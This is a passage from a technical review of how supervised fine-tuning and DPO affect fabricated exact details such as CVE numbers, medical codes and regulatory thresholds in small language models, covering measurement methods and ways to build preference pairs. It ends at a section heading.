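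The reported 0% recall for uncommon names rests on three questions, because Porwal and colleagues stopped testing a function once the model failed a test on it. The model did little better with the transparent names. When it had to pick the correct name from a list of similar ones, it succeeded for only one of the nine functions it had just named. It had probably been working out likely names from the descriptions, which can work for "add_data" but not for a CVE number.

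The study suggests that 1,260 examples can teach a model to write fluently about a product without teaching it the product's exact names. It didn't compare the fine-tuned model with the untrained one, so it can't show that fine-tuning increased fabrication.

### Training on facts the model does not know

Suppose a training example pairs a question about the CVE number of an obscure flaw with the correct number. If the model has not already learned that number, it can lower its training error only by memorising it or by becoming more likely to produce some number. After many such examples, the model may confidently give a number whenever it is asked this kind of question. Researchers had suggested for some years that training models to imitate answers could teach them to answer questions even when they don't know the answer.

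Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test of the idea with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled many answers. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data.

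The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. The harm came later. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set, and accuracy is in percent. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the known ones raises accuracy to about 40.6%. Learning all the unknown ones as well lowers it to 36.4%.

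The damage extended to facts that the model had known well. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, a version trained only on unknown facts was 95.6% accurate at the best stopping point and 55.8% accurate after 50 passes. Learning unknown facts also hurt accuracy on types of question absent from the training data, but by less than half as much.

Removing the unknown facts before training prevented most of the late decline, as did replacing their answers with "I don't know". The model trained to abstain in this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so abstaining made its answers more reliable but also lost some correct ones.

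Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may carry the same risk if it adds new knowledge, but they did not test this. The chosen answer in a preference pair, like a fine-tuning example, can contain a fact that the model never stored.

### Imitation or interference

Later experiments confirmed the effect in small open models but cast doubt on the explanation. For *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In their main example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy held steady.

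They then taught a model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented places had name-like labels, while random labels never lowered it by more than 4 points. With 10,000 new facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the labels became more name-like. This suggests that the harm did not come only from imitating unknown answers, which should have done equal damage with both kinds of label.

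Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause. A model stores similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

This result does not show that fine-tuning a model on CVE numbers is safe. In the experiment, each question contained a random label and the answer was a country. When a user asks for the CVE number of a named flaw, the question contains the name, and the names of software products and flaws often overlap. CVE numbers also closely resemble one another, so facts about them might interfere with each other too.

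The experiment also measured only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right. A model can fabricate more in another way, by becoming more willing to answer questions about things it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found signs of this in Qwen3-4B. They took ordinary chat answers, checked which of the factual claims the model could already recall, and built three training sets with different shares of such claims. The prompts were the same, and each set contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The researchers then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people:

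| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but the two that were also trained on unknown claims almost stopped refusing, as the imitation account predicts. Interference and imitation may therefore both occur. Interference would damage facts the model had stored, and imitation would make it answer when it has nothing stored. The evidence for imitation comes from one model and one dataset, and the training answers with only unknown claims were also shorter.

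The table also shows that training only on known claims made the remaining answers more reliable but produced far fewer correct facts than training on the half-and-half set. In their main comparison, Becker and colleagues kept most of the original training text and removed only claims that the model could not recall. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, correct claims in the biographies fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while incorrect ones fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000.

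The mix of known and unknown facts within a topic also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented people with four attributes: birth year, death year, field of study and university. They replaced some known facts about one attribute with unknown ones. If other known facts about that attribute stayed in the training data, accuracy fell slowly at first. If the unknown facts were the only ones about that attribute, even a small number did severe damage. A dataset for teaching a small model CVE numbers could easily resemble this worst case, because almost every number in it may be new to the model.

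Dang and colleagues linked the damage to attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier word when it predicts the next. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question. It could still name a university, but its answer depended less on which person the question was about. The problem spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even when their meaning differed. This is a concern for specialised datasets, which often use a few fixed question templates.

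### Limiting the damage during fine-tuning

The order of training can help. Dang and colleagues first trained a model only on unknown facts, then added known facts, which made up 20% of the total data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest updating only the model's attention layers if the developer does not need it to learn new facts. In their test, a model trained this way kept 93.1% accuracy on known facts outside the training set but learned only 1% of the new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on those known facts at 78.0%.

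For developers who do want to add facts, the paper proposes self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts and freeze a copy. They then continue training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty if the model's output probabilities drift from the copy's. This reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. The frozen copy works much like the reference model in DPO. The method protects facts the model already has, but the experiment did not test whether it also stops the model from guessing about facts it lacks.

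Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, change how the model learns from the words that carry facts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning pushes the probability of every word in an example answer towards 1, including a doubtful date or amount. PRISM weakens this push where a factual claim has little support. In a preparatory step, software splits each example answer into single claims and marks the words that state them. Each sentence receives a risk score between 0 and 1, and if it relies directly on an earlier sentence with a higher score, it takes over that score. PRISM then adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

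loss = usual loss + λ × average of [r × −log(1 − p)]

The average runs over the fact-bearing words. For each word, p is the probability the model assigns to it, and r is the risk score of its sentence. The penalty grows as p approaches 1, which discourages the model from becoming very confident in a word in a risky sentence. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

PRISM penalises a word only if it is the model's top choice and would remain so if its probability shrank from p to (1 − r)p, where r is the sentence's risk score. Suppose p is 0.8 and r is 0.5. The word's probability would shrink to 0.4, and the combined probability of all other words would triple from 0.2 to 0.6. If the next most likely word started at 0.1, it would rise to 0.3, which is below 0.4, so the penalty would apply. It would not apply if that word started at 0.15, because it would rise to 0.45. Oddly, sentences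 with the maximum risk score never receive the penalty, because their words' probabilities would shrink to zero.

Xu and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B, and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, may be noise, because it appeared at λ = 0.1, while λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.5 gave scores slightly below those of ordinary fine-tuning.

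All three tests were source-grounded. Two supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked whether the output agreed with a reference text. PRISM might therefore suit a problem like the invented amounts in financial summaries, where a program can check whether the source supports a figure. Xu and colleagues did not test that case, and their training data were general chats rather than material from one field. They also did not test whether PRISM reduces invented identifiers in answers from memory.

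## Measuring the fault and finding its cause before training

A developer who wants to reduce fabrication first needs a baseline of how often the model states wrong details and how often it declines to answer. The next step is to find out why the details are wrong, because preference tuning is more likely to help with some causes than with others.

### Writing and scoring the questions

Measuring the fault starts with a list of the facts that are critical in the domain. A security team might list the CVE number, the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw, while a pharmacist might list the dose, the unit and the daily maximum. Each detail needs its own score. If a model gives the right product, severity and date for a flaw but the wrong CVE number, its average score is 75%, but the reader will look up the wrong record.

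The questions and answers should come from the registry or official documents that professionals in the field rely on. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used software to draw 6,000 closed-book questions from such sources. Each question had to have one right answer, include all the context it needed and state the expected format. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because several cases have done so, the final version specifies a Privy Council case from 2020. The software also dropped questions about a source rather than its subject, such as when someone last edited a documentation page.

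Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer only if confident and said that abstaining was better than being wrong. This kind of instruction can change how often a model abstains, so the developer should use the same wording before and after training. The developer can also ask the original general model the same questions to see whether specialisation caused the fault.

A program can score most exact details by converting the model's answer and the reference answer to the same units and format, so that 500 mg matches 0.5 g, and then checking whether they are identical. Standard matching routines usually ignore capitals, articles and punctuation, as the one in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) does. This is harmless for most names, but a routine that deletes every full stop turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg and so counts a tenfold error as correct.

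The program must also find the value within a longer answer. When Pandey accepted correct answers inside full sentences, along with partial matches, one model's score rose from 14.6% to about 21%. The developer should decide in advance how much rounding to allow. Jackson and colleagues counted "25" as only partially correct when the answer was 24.8. An identifier must match exactly. If a question is too open for a program to score, a language model can grade the answers, but such graders have biases.

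### Two checks for identifiers

An identifier can be wrong because it does not exist or because it belongs to something else. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, measured both errors with SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each medical concept a numeric code. They marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked three large commercial models, which newer versions have since replaced, for the code of each phrase. The middle column follows from the other two:

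| Model | Right code | Real code, wrong concept | Code that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |

Checking only whether a code exists would catch between a fifth and a third of the wrong codes. The middle column probably overstates the number of serious errors, because many of the reference codes came from the researchers' own commercial software. Some mismatches may also be slightly broader or narrower terms for the same condition.

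In another test, the models had to find the phrases themselves. When they gave codes from memory, 68% of Opus's answers were correct and 11% of its codes did not exist. When they chose from five candidates supplied by a search tool, nonexistent codes almost disappeared, but only 20% of Opus's answers were correct. A developer who tracked only nonexistent codes would have seen an improvement and missed the fall in accuracy.

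SNOMED codes end in a check digit, and in most of the tests more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong one. A program can therefore reject nearly all of them without looking them up in the catalogue. CVE numbers have no check digit, so they can't be screened this way.

Asking the model whether an identifier is real is not a reliable check. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, ChatGPT did not flag any of the 100 fake CVE numbers when asked directly. Nonexistent identifiers should also be counted separately from real ones assigned to the wrong flaw. The study's 6% figure for nonexistent numbers includes every number that was not fully correct, even those with the right year and the wrong digits, so some may be real numbers that belong to other flaws.

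Methods for auditing scholarly references can be adapted to check CVE numbers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first looks up the identifier and then compares the registered title with the cited one. This catches fabricated references that carry the valid identifier of an unrelated paper, a problem described in *CiteCheck* (2026). *MagTrace* (2026) also searches by title, so that a real paper with a faulty identifier does not count as an invented one. It left 41 of its 589 citations unscored because the closest title was too similar to reject the citation but too different to accept it. For a CVE number, the equivalent check compares the product and flaw in the official record with those in the question.

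The developer should also note which registry and release the answers came from. Without the search tool, about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes in Born and colleagues' tests were real but withdrawn. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests and other observations. Some of these were valid for the phrase but useless to a system that expects SNOMED codes.

### Four rates from three counts

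Suppose that a model answers C of N questions correctly, gives a wrong value for W and abstains on A. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) sets out formulas for the four rates that matter here:

- accuracy = C/N
- fabrication rate over all questions = W/N
- fabrication rate over answered questions = W/(C + W)
- abstention rate = A/N

The following made-up example shows two models with the same accuracy:

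| 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | 60 | 15 |
| Abstained | 10 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Fabrication rate, all questions | 60% | 15% |
| Fabrication rate, answered questions | 67% | 33% |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 55% |

Model A gives its users four times as many false details. Real small models can differ in this way too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both correctly described 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about. Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often.

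The fabrication rate over all questions can fall even if the model has not learned which answers to withhold. If training made Model A withhold half of its answers at random, it would have 15 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 55 abstentions. Its fabrication rate over all questions would halve to 30%, but the rate over answered questions would still be 67%. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. The newer model's fabrication rate over all questions was about two-thirds lower, but the model was still wrong on 54% of the questions it answered, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

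Neither fabrication rate means much without the abstention rate, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a rate of zero by both measures. Even the abstention rate doesn't show whether the model is declining questions it could have answered. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) measures this by listing the questions a model gets right under a baseline prompt and counting how many of them it declines under other conditions. A developer can make the same comparison after training if the baseline records the outcome of every question, not just the totals.

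Published "hallucination rates" are often not comparable because papers define the term differently. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* divides wrong answers by all questions (W/N), while Jackson and colleagues divide them by all answers that were not fully correct, including abstentions. Model A's rate is 60% by the first definition and 86% (60/70) by the second.

### Testing whether the model has stored a fact

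These rates do not show whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but fails to recall it. To separate the two cases, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Six questions are used to classify the fact, and the other four are multiple-choice versions.

Two prompts test whether the model has stored a fact by imitating the training text in which the fact probably appeared. For a fact about the Scottish band Love and Money, the first prompt gives the start of the band's Wikipedia article, which lists the founders and breaks off just before the bassist's name, and the model has to continue it. The second prompt gives the same context but ends with a direct question about the bassist. The model must answer without reasoning first, so that it can't work out the name from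 other facts.

Four questions test the model's recall without showing it the article. Two ask for the bassist's name, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. The other two name the bassist and ask for the band.

The model answers each question eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a grader marks the answers. The question's score is the fraction of answers that are correct, excluding abstentions and answers at the wrong level of detail. A question passes if its score is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues consider a fact stored if at least one of the two article-like prompts passes, and known if all four recall questions pass.

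The strongest models they tested, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall 25–33% of them, according to the introduction (the results section says 26–34%). The results for Google's Gemma 3 models, also without reasoning, look very different at the small end:

| Gemma 3 | Stored | Known | Stored but not known | Share of stored facts known |
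|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 13.5% | 6% |
| 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 24% |
| 12B | 63.8% | 23.8% | 40.2% | 37% |
| 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 40.2% | 47% |

(The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding, and because a few facts passed the recall questions but neither storage test.)

Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that recall is the main bottleneck holds for the largest models but not for the smallest. The 4-billion-parameter model had not stored 57% of the facts and could not reliably recall another 33% that it had stored. At 12 billion parameters, the two shares were about equal, at 36% and 40%.

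They also argue that making a model larger increases what it stores without necessarily improving its recall. Gemma 3's recall does seem to have improved with size, since the share of stored facts that the model knew rose from 6% to 47% (last column). Recall failures grew as a share of all facts mainly because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall.

The share of missing facts is probably higher for specialist identifiers than for the facts in the table. WikiProfile covers only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pretraining, while many CVE numbers are rare in any training text. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B had stored far fewer facts from rarely visited pages than from popular ones. In the largest models, the gap was only a few percentage points. Developers should therefore run the test on documents from their own field.

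For CVE numbers, the developer needs a document that describes the flaw first and gives the number later, as some vendors' advisories do. An official record usually begins with the number, which leaves no earlier text with which to prompt the model. Requiring the model to pass all four recall questions may also be too strict. If users only ever ask for the number of a named flaw, the model doesn't need to name the flaw from its number.

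Eight answers per question are enough to estimate a total but not to classify a single fact with confidence. Calderon and colleagues found that with eight answers the share of questions passed was stable to within half a percentage point. But a model that gives the right answer 40% of the time would pass about one time in six by getting at least five of the eight right. The scores are also a poor measure of fabrication. A model that answers correctly once and says "I don't know" seven times gets a perfect score, so the counts of wrong answers and abstentions have to come from the baseline.

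### Three causes and what preference tuning can do about them

The developer can now sort the baseline errors by cause. If the right value was in the text supplied to the model, the model misread or ignored it. If the value was not supplied, the storage test separates facts the model has stored but recalls unreliably from facts it probably lacks. Most projects will have a mixture, and the proportions indicate how much a given kind of training could achieve.

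When a model has not stored a fact, preference tuning has no correct answer to make more probable. A preference pair whose chosen answer contains the right number may carry the risks of training on unknown facts. A pair that prefers abstention could reduce fabrication, but it would not add correct answers. This is an inference, partly from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which supervised training on "I don't know" answers made the answers the model still gave more reliable.

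The missing fact has to come from a lookup or from heavy training on the registry itself. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes training of this kind on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. The exact match rate rose from under 1% to 97%. After further training on variations in wording, the rate on real clinical notes was 69.2%. ICD-10 groups related diagnoses under related codes, so a model can learn patterns that CVE numbers don't have.

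When the model has stored a fact but recalls it unreliably, preference tuning could in principle raise the probability of the right answer. The most direct evidence suggests that ordinary DPO does little. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions and tested them on different facts, without letting them reason first. These are my averages of the reported changes in accuracy across the three models and three sets of questions:

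| Training method | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed set of pairs | +1.0 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +2.7 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | +4.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning | +10.1 points |

In the reinforcement learning runs, the model kept generating new answers during training, and a grader rewarded the correct ones. The DPO pairs stayed the same, so the result may not apply to DPO with regularly refreshed pairs, which Yang and colleagues did not test. They rewarded and measured only correct answers, so the study doesn't show whether any of the methods made the models abstain more often. No method made a meaningful difference on a fourth set of questions, SimpleQA, where the untrained models scored only 4–5%.

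Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Of the questions the model at first got wrong, reinforcement learning corrected about 84% of those where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times, about 52% where it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% where it had never appeared. They conclude that the training mostly makes existing answers more probable and adds few new facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that training on rare facts enabled the model to produce common facts that it previously could not.

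Repeated sampling is a useful test of whether a model has stored an identifier, because lucky guesses are unlikely. A model guessing evenly among 100,000 possible five-digit endings for a CVE number would find the right one at least once in 128 attempts only about 0.1% of the time. Even one correct answer is therefore fairly good evidence that the model has stored the number.

Letting the model reason before it answers takes fewer resources than training, but it may not help a small model much. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored but unrecalled facts in models trained to reason. Gemma 3 4B, which they only prompted to reason step by step, gained just 3.6 percentage points, measured across all facts, and its correct answers became less consistent.

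Preference tuning is more likely to work when the source contains the right value. The chosen answer can then contain that value and the rejected answer a wrong one, and learning to copy from the source would also help the model with new documents. This too is an inference, because neither Pandey nor Yang and colleagues tested preference tuning on such errors.

Pandey's results suggest that these errors can be common in small models. He gave four models, with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, passages that contained the answer to each question. The largest model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without a passage, or about 21% with the looser scoring. Adding the passages also made it fail about 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

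The models would probably do better than these figures suggest on a well-prepared source-grounded task. Pandey selected passages because they contained the words of the answer, so some may not have answered the question. He also compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter. Gemma 3 4B's far higher score on FACTS Grounding also suggests that better results are possible, although that is a different kind of test.

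The choice of training pairs depends on the types of error the model makes. Of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, 61% had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% the model declined to answer although the passage contained the answer. Pairs that reward abstention could make these unnecessary refusals more common. Before building any pairs, a developer can give the model only the sentence that contains the value. If the model then answers correctly, shortening the input may solve the problem without training.

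## Building the chosen and rejected answers

Once a developer knows which errors to train against, the next job is to build the preference pairs. Suppose a safety officer at a hydrogen storage site gives a small model a safety standard and asks what pressure limit applies to the site's tanks. The tanks run at 75 MPa (megapascals, a unit of pressure), and the standard sets a limit of 70 MPa. The model replies that the limit is 75 MPa. (These figures come from a research benchmark that partly reconstructed its Chinese standards, so they may not match any real regulation.)

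The developer can build a pair for this question in four ways:

| Construction | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the model's own answers | A sampled answer that gives 70 MPa | A sampled answer that gives 75 MPa |
| Change one detail | A correct answer that gives 70 MPa | The same text with 80 MPa |
| Use "I don't know", if the model can find the limit | "70 MPa" | "I don't know" |
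| Use "I don't know", if it cannot | "I don't know" | "75 MPa" |
| Repair existing preference data | A short correct answer that a rater had rejected | A fluent answer with 75 MPa that the rater had preferred |

### Ranking the model's own answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built preference pairs without human raters. They sampled several answers from the model for each prompt, such as a request for a short biography. GPT-3.5 split each answer into individual claims, and a smaller model judged whether Wikipedia supported each one. Each answer's score was the share of its claims judged to be supported. They compared every two answers to the same prompt, labelling the one with the higher score as chosen and the other as rejected. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave 13,320 pairs, minus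 any ties.

A second version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and a model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. If 17 of the 20 answers gave the same birth year, the claim scored 0.85.

Both versions helped Llama-2, an open model of that time with 7 billion parameters. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, training on pairs scored against Wikipedia cut wrong claims per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised correct ones from 12.2 to 17.1. Training on pairs scored by confidence cut wrong claims to 2.1, but correct ones also fell slightly, to 11.3. On medical questions the Wikipedia version was clearly better, with 3.5 wrong claims per answer compared with 4.8 for the confidence version.

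Confidence scoring is risky for exact details because a model can make the same mistake every time. If it gives the same wrong limit, 75 MPa, in all 20 attempts, that answer gets a perfect score. The recurring figures in Li and Liu's financial summaries suggest that specialised models can develop this problem.

Checking is simpler when a question has one exact answer. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each factual question and used a language model to compare them with a reference answer. They paired right answers with wrong ones and kept at most eight pairs per question. If three answers about the storage tanks gave 70 MPa and five gave 75 MPa, they would keep eight of the 15 possible pairs at random.

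A question produces a pair only if the model answers it correctly sometimes and incorrectly at other times. For Qwen2-7B, only 11,485 of 24,000 questions met this condition. The study's other counts imply that the model was right every time on about 5,400 questions and never right on about 7,200. Questions about facts the model has not stored mostly fall into the last group, so this method avoids training the model to state those facts, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain when asked about them.

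The training raised accuracy on held-out closed-book questions from 56.3% to 58.8% for Qwen2-7B and from 48.2% to 57.4% for Baichuan1-Chat, an older Chinese model. The small gain for Qwen2-7B is similar to Yang and colleagues' result for DPO on fixed pairs, but the gain for Baichuan1-Chat shows that some models can benefit much more.

The better of two long answers may still contain errors. If it gives the right pressure limit but misstates who needs a certificate, training on it as the chosen answer makes both statements more probable. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a checking model to label every sentence, then ignored false sentences in the chosen answer and true sentences in the rejected one during training. The share of correct sentences from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO on the same data.

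The checking model that built these pairs also graded the results. With FactScore, a separate grader that checks individual claims, the score rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%. By that measure, the trained model made fewer false claims per answer (18.6 instead of 21.3), but the number of true claims hardly changed.

Ranking can also favour short answers, because answers with fewer false claims are often shorter. DPO may then teach the model to write less instead of more accurately. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) guards against this by pairing only answers whose lengths differ by at most 10%. It also requires the share of correct claims to differ by more than 10 percentage points, so that small grading errors are less likely to decide which answer is chosen. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) addresses grading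 errors by combining several automatic checks to label pairs of summaries.

### Changing one detail

A developer can create a rejected answer by putting one mistake into a correct answer, instead of waiting for the model to make one. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call DetailDPO, in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*. Their models received one to 15 regulatory documents and had to judge whether a described facility complied, list the relevant requirements, and quote the passages that supported them.

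The documents contained the right values, so the study is about misreading rather than missing knowledge. In the storage-tank example, which comes from this study, the untrained model copied the facility's own operating pressure from the question.

Liu and colleagues divide the errors into five types and use a rule to create each one:

| Type of error | Correct detail | Altered detail | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
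| Threshold | 70 MPa | 80 MPa | Multiply the number by 0.8–0.9 or 1.1–1.2 |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar | Replace the unit but keep the number |
| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems | Broaden or narrow the scope |
| Obligation level | Operators shall hold a certificate | Operators should hold a certificate | Replace the word that sets the obligation |
| Condition | Certificate required above 50 MPa | Certificate required | Change or drop the condition |

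The chosen and rejected answers are identical except for the altered detail, which puts most of the training signal on that detail, according to Liu and colleagues' analysis. The altered answers are also plausible enough to be dangerous. The unit error in the table keeps the familiar number but lowers the limit tenfold, because a bar is a tenth of a megapascal.

However, the threshold rule can miss errors that the model actually makes. It turns 70 MPa into a value between 56 and 63 or between 77 and 84, so it would never produce the 75 MPa that the model gave. To cover such errors, a developer could also use wrong values from elsewhere in the prompt, or values that the model has given by mistake.

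The researchers combined 172 regulatory documents from China, the United States and the European Union with 150 synthetic ones to build test cases. From each case they derived up to five pairs of chosen and rejected answers, one for each type of error. They used 10,000 of the 13,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. No document in the test set appeared in the training or validation data. Otherwise, the model could have memorised a pressure limit in training and repeated it in testing. But synthetic documents made from the same template could still appear in both the training and test sets.

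The main measure is the Detail Error Rate:

Detail Error Rate = wrong details / all details in the reference answers

Each requirement has five details, one for each type of error. If a reference answer lists two requirements, and the model gives one wrong threshold and leaves out one condition, the rate is 2/10, or 0.2. Numbers and units must match exactly. For the other three types, the program compares the two passages and accepts a match if enough words overlap, and people decide borderline cases.

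This measure counts only details in the reference answer, so an invented extra requirement would not raise the rate. Word overlap can also miss a change in a single important word. In a marked clause of more than ten words, replacing "shall" with "should" would leave an overlap above 0.9, and the program would accept it without human review.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B were as follows:

| Training | All details | Threshold | Unit | Scope | Level | Condition |
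|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| DetailDPO | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

DetailDPO reduced the error rate by 61% compared with the original model and by 27% compared with ordinary DPO. The trained models' overall error rates varied by only about 0.01 across three training runs, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Threshold errors fell most, by 70%. Unit errors fell by 56%, the smallest relative drop, and remained the most common type.

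The improvement was similar at other sizes. The rate fell from 0.22 to 0.08 for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, from 0.14 to 0.06 for the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 0.31 to 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model made fewer errors than the 72-billion-parameter model had made before training.

Longer inputs remained harder. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rate after training was 0.08 on inputs of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens and 0.15 on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000. The average of 0.11 is too high for unsupervised use. If errors were independent, only about 56% of requirements would have all five details right, up from 19% for the original model.

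The comparison with ordinary DPO is less informative than it looks. Liu and colleagues generated the rejected answers for ordinary DPO at random, which probably made them easy to tell from the chosen ones. They did not test pairs ranked from the model's own answers, in which the rejected answers would contain mistakes the model makes. DetailDPO also had an extra training term for accurate quotations, but this explains little of its advantage, because removing the term raised the error rate only to 0.12.

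### When to choose "I don't know"

The third construction covers facts that the model cannot supply. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it in a competition for systems that answer questions about photographs, such as when the car in the picture went out of production. The systems could search a collection of entries about pictured objects and, in some tasks, web pages. A correct answer scored one point, a wrong answer lost one, and "I don't know" scored zero. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right was above 50%, as under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a 50% threshold.

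The team built two kinds of pairs. When its system could answer a question, the correct answer was chosen and "I don't know" was rejected. When the system could not, "I don't know" was chosen and a fabricated answer was rejected. Without the first kind of pair, the model could learn to decline every question.

Xia and colleagues decided which questions were answerable by checking whether their system answered them correctly. This treats a misread source like a missing fact. If the storage standard is in the prompt and the model keeps answering 75 MPa, the question would be labelled unanswerable and the model would be trained to decline it. A pair with 70 MPa as the chosen answer and 75 MPa as the rejected one would be more useful. The developer can reserve "I don't know" for cases where the value is neither in the prompt nor, according to the storage test, in the model.

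The grader's mistakes can also become training labels. Xia and colleagues graded answers locally using GPT-4o-mini with a strict prompt because its results came closest to the official scores, but it marked many answers wrong that people would have accepted. If a grader like this labels the training questions, it can mark answerable ones as unanswerable and so train the model to decline them. The labels also apply only to one system, so the developer needs to rebuild them after changing the model or the search tool.

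The team came second in two of the three tasks and first in the third. Its system also used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a search pipeline, and Xia and colleagues give no separate result for DPO, so the rankings don't show how well the pairs worked. They describe the training as "highly unstable" and chose among many trained versions. Some combinations of versions did much better on the team's own validation data but lost that advantage in the official evaluation.

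### Repairing existing preference data

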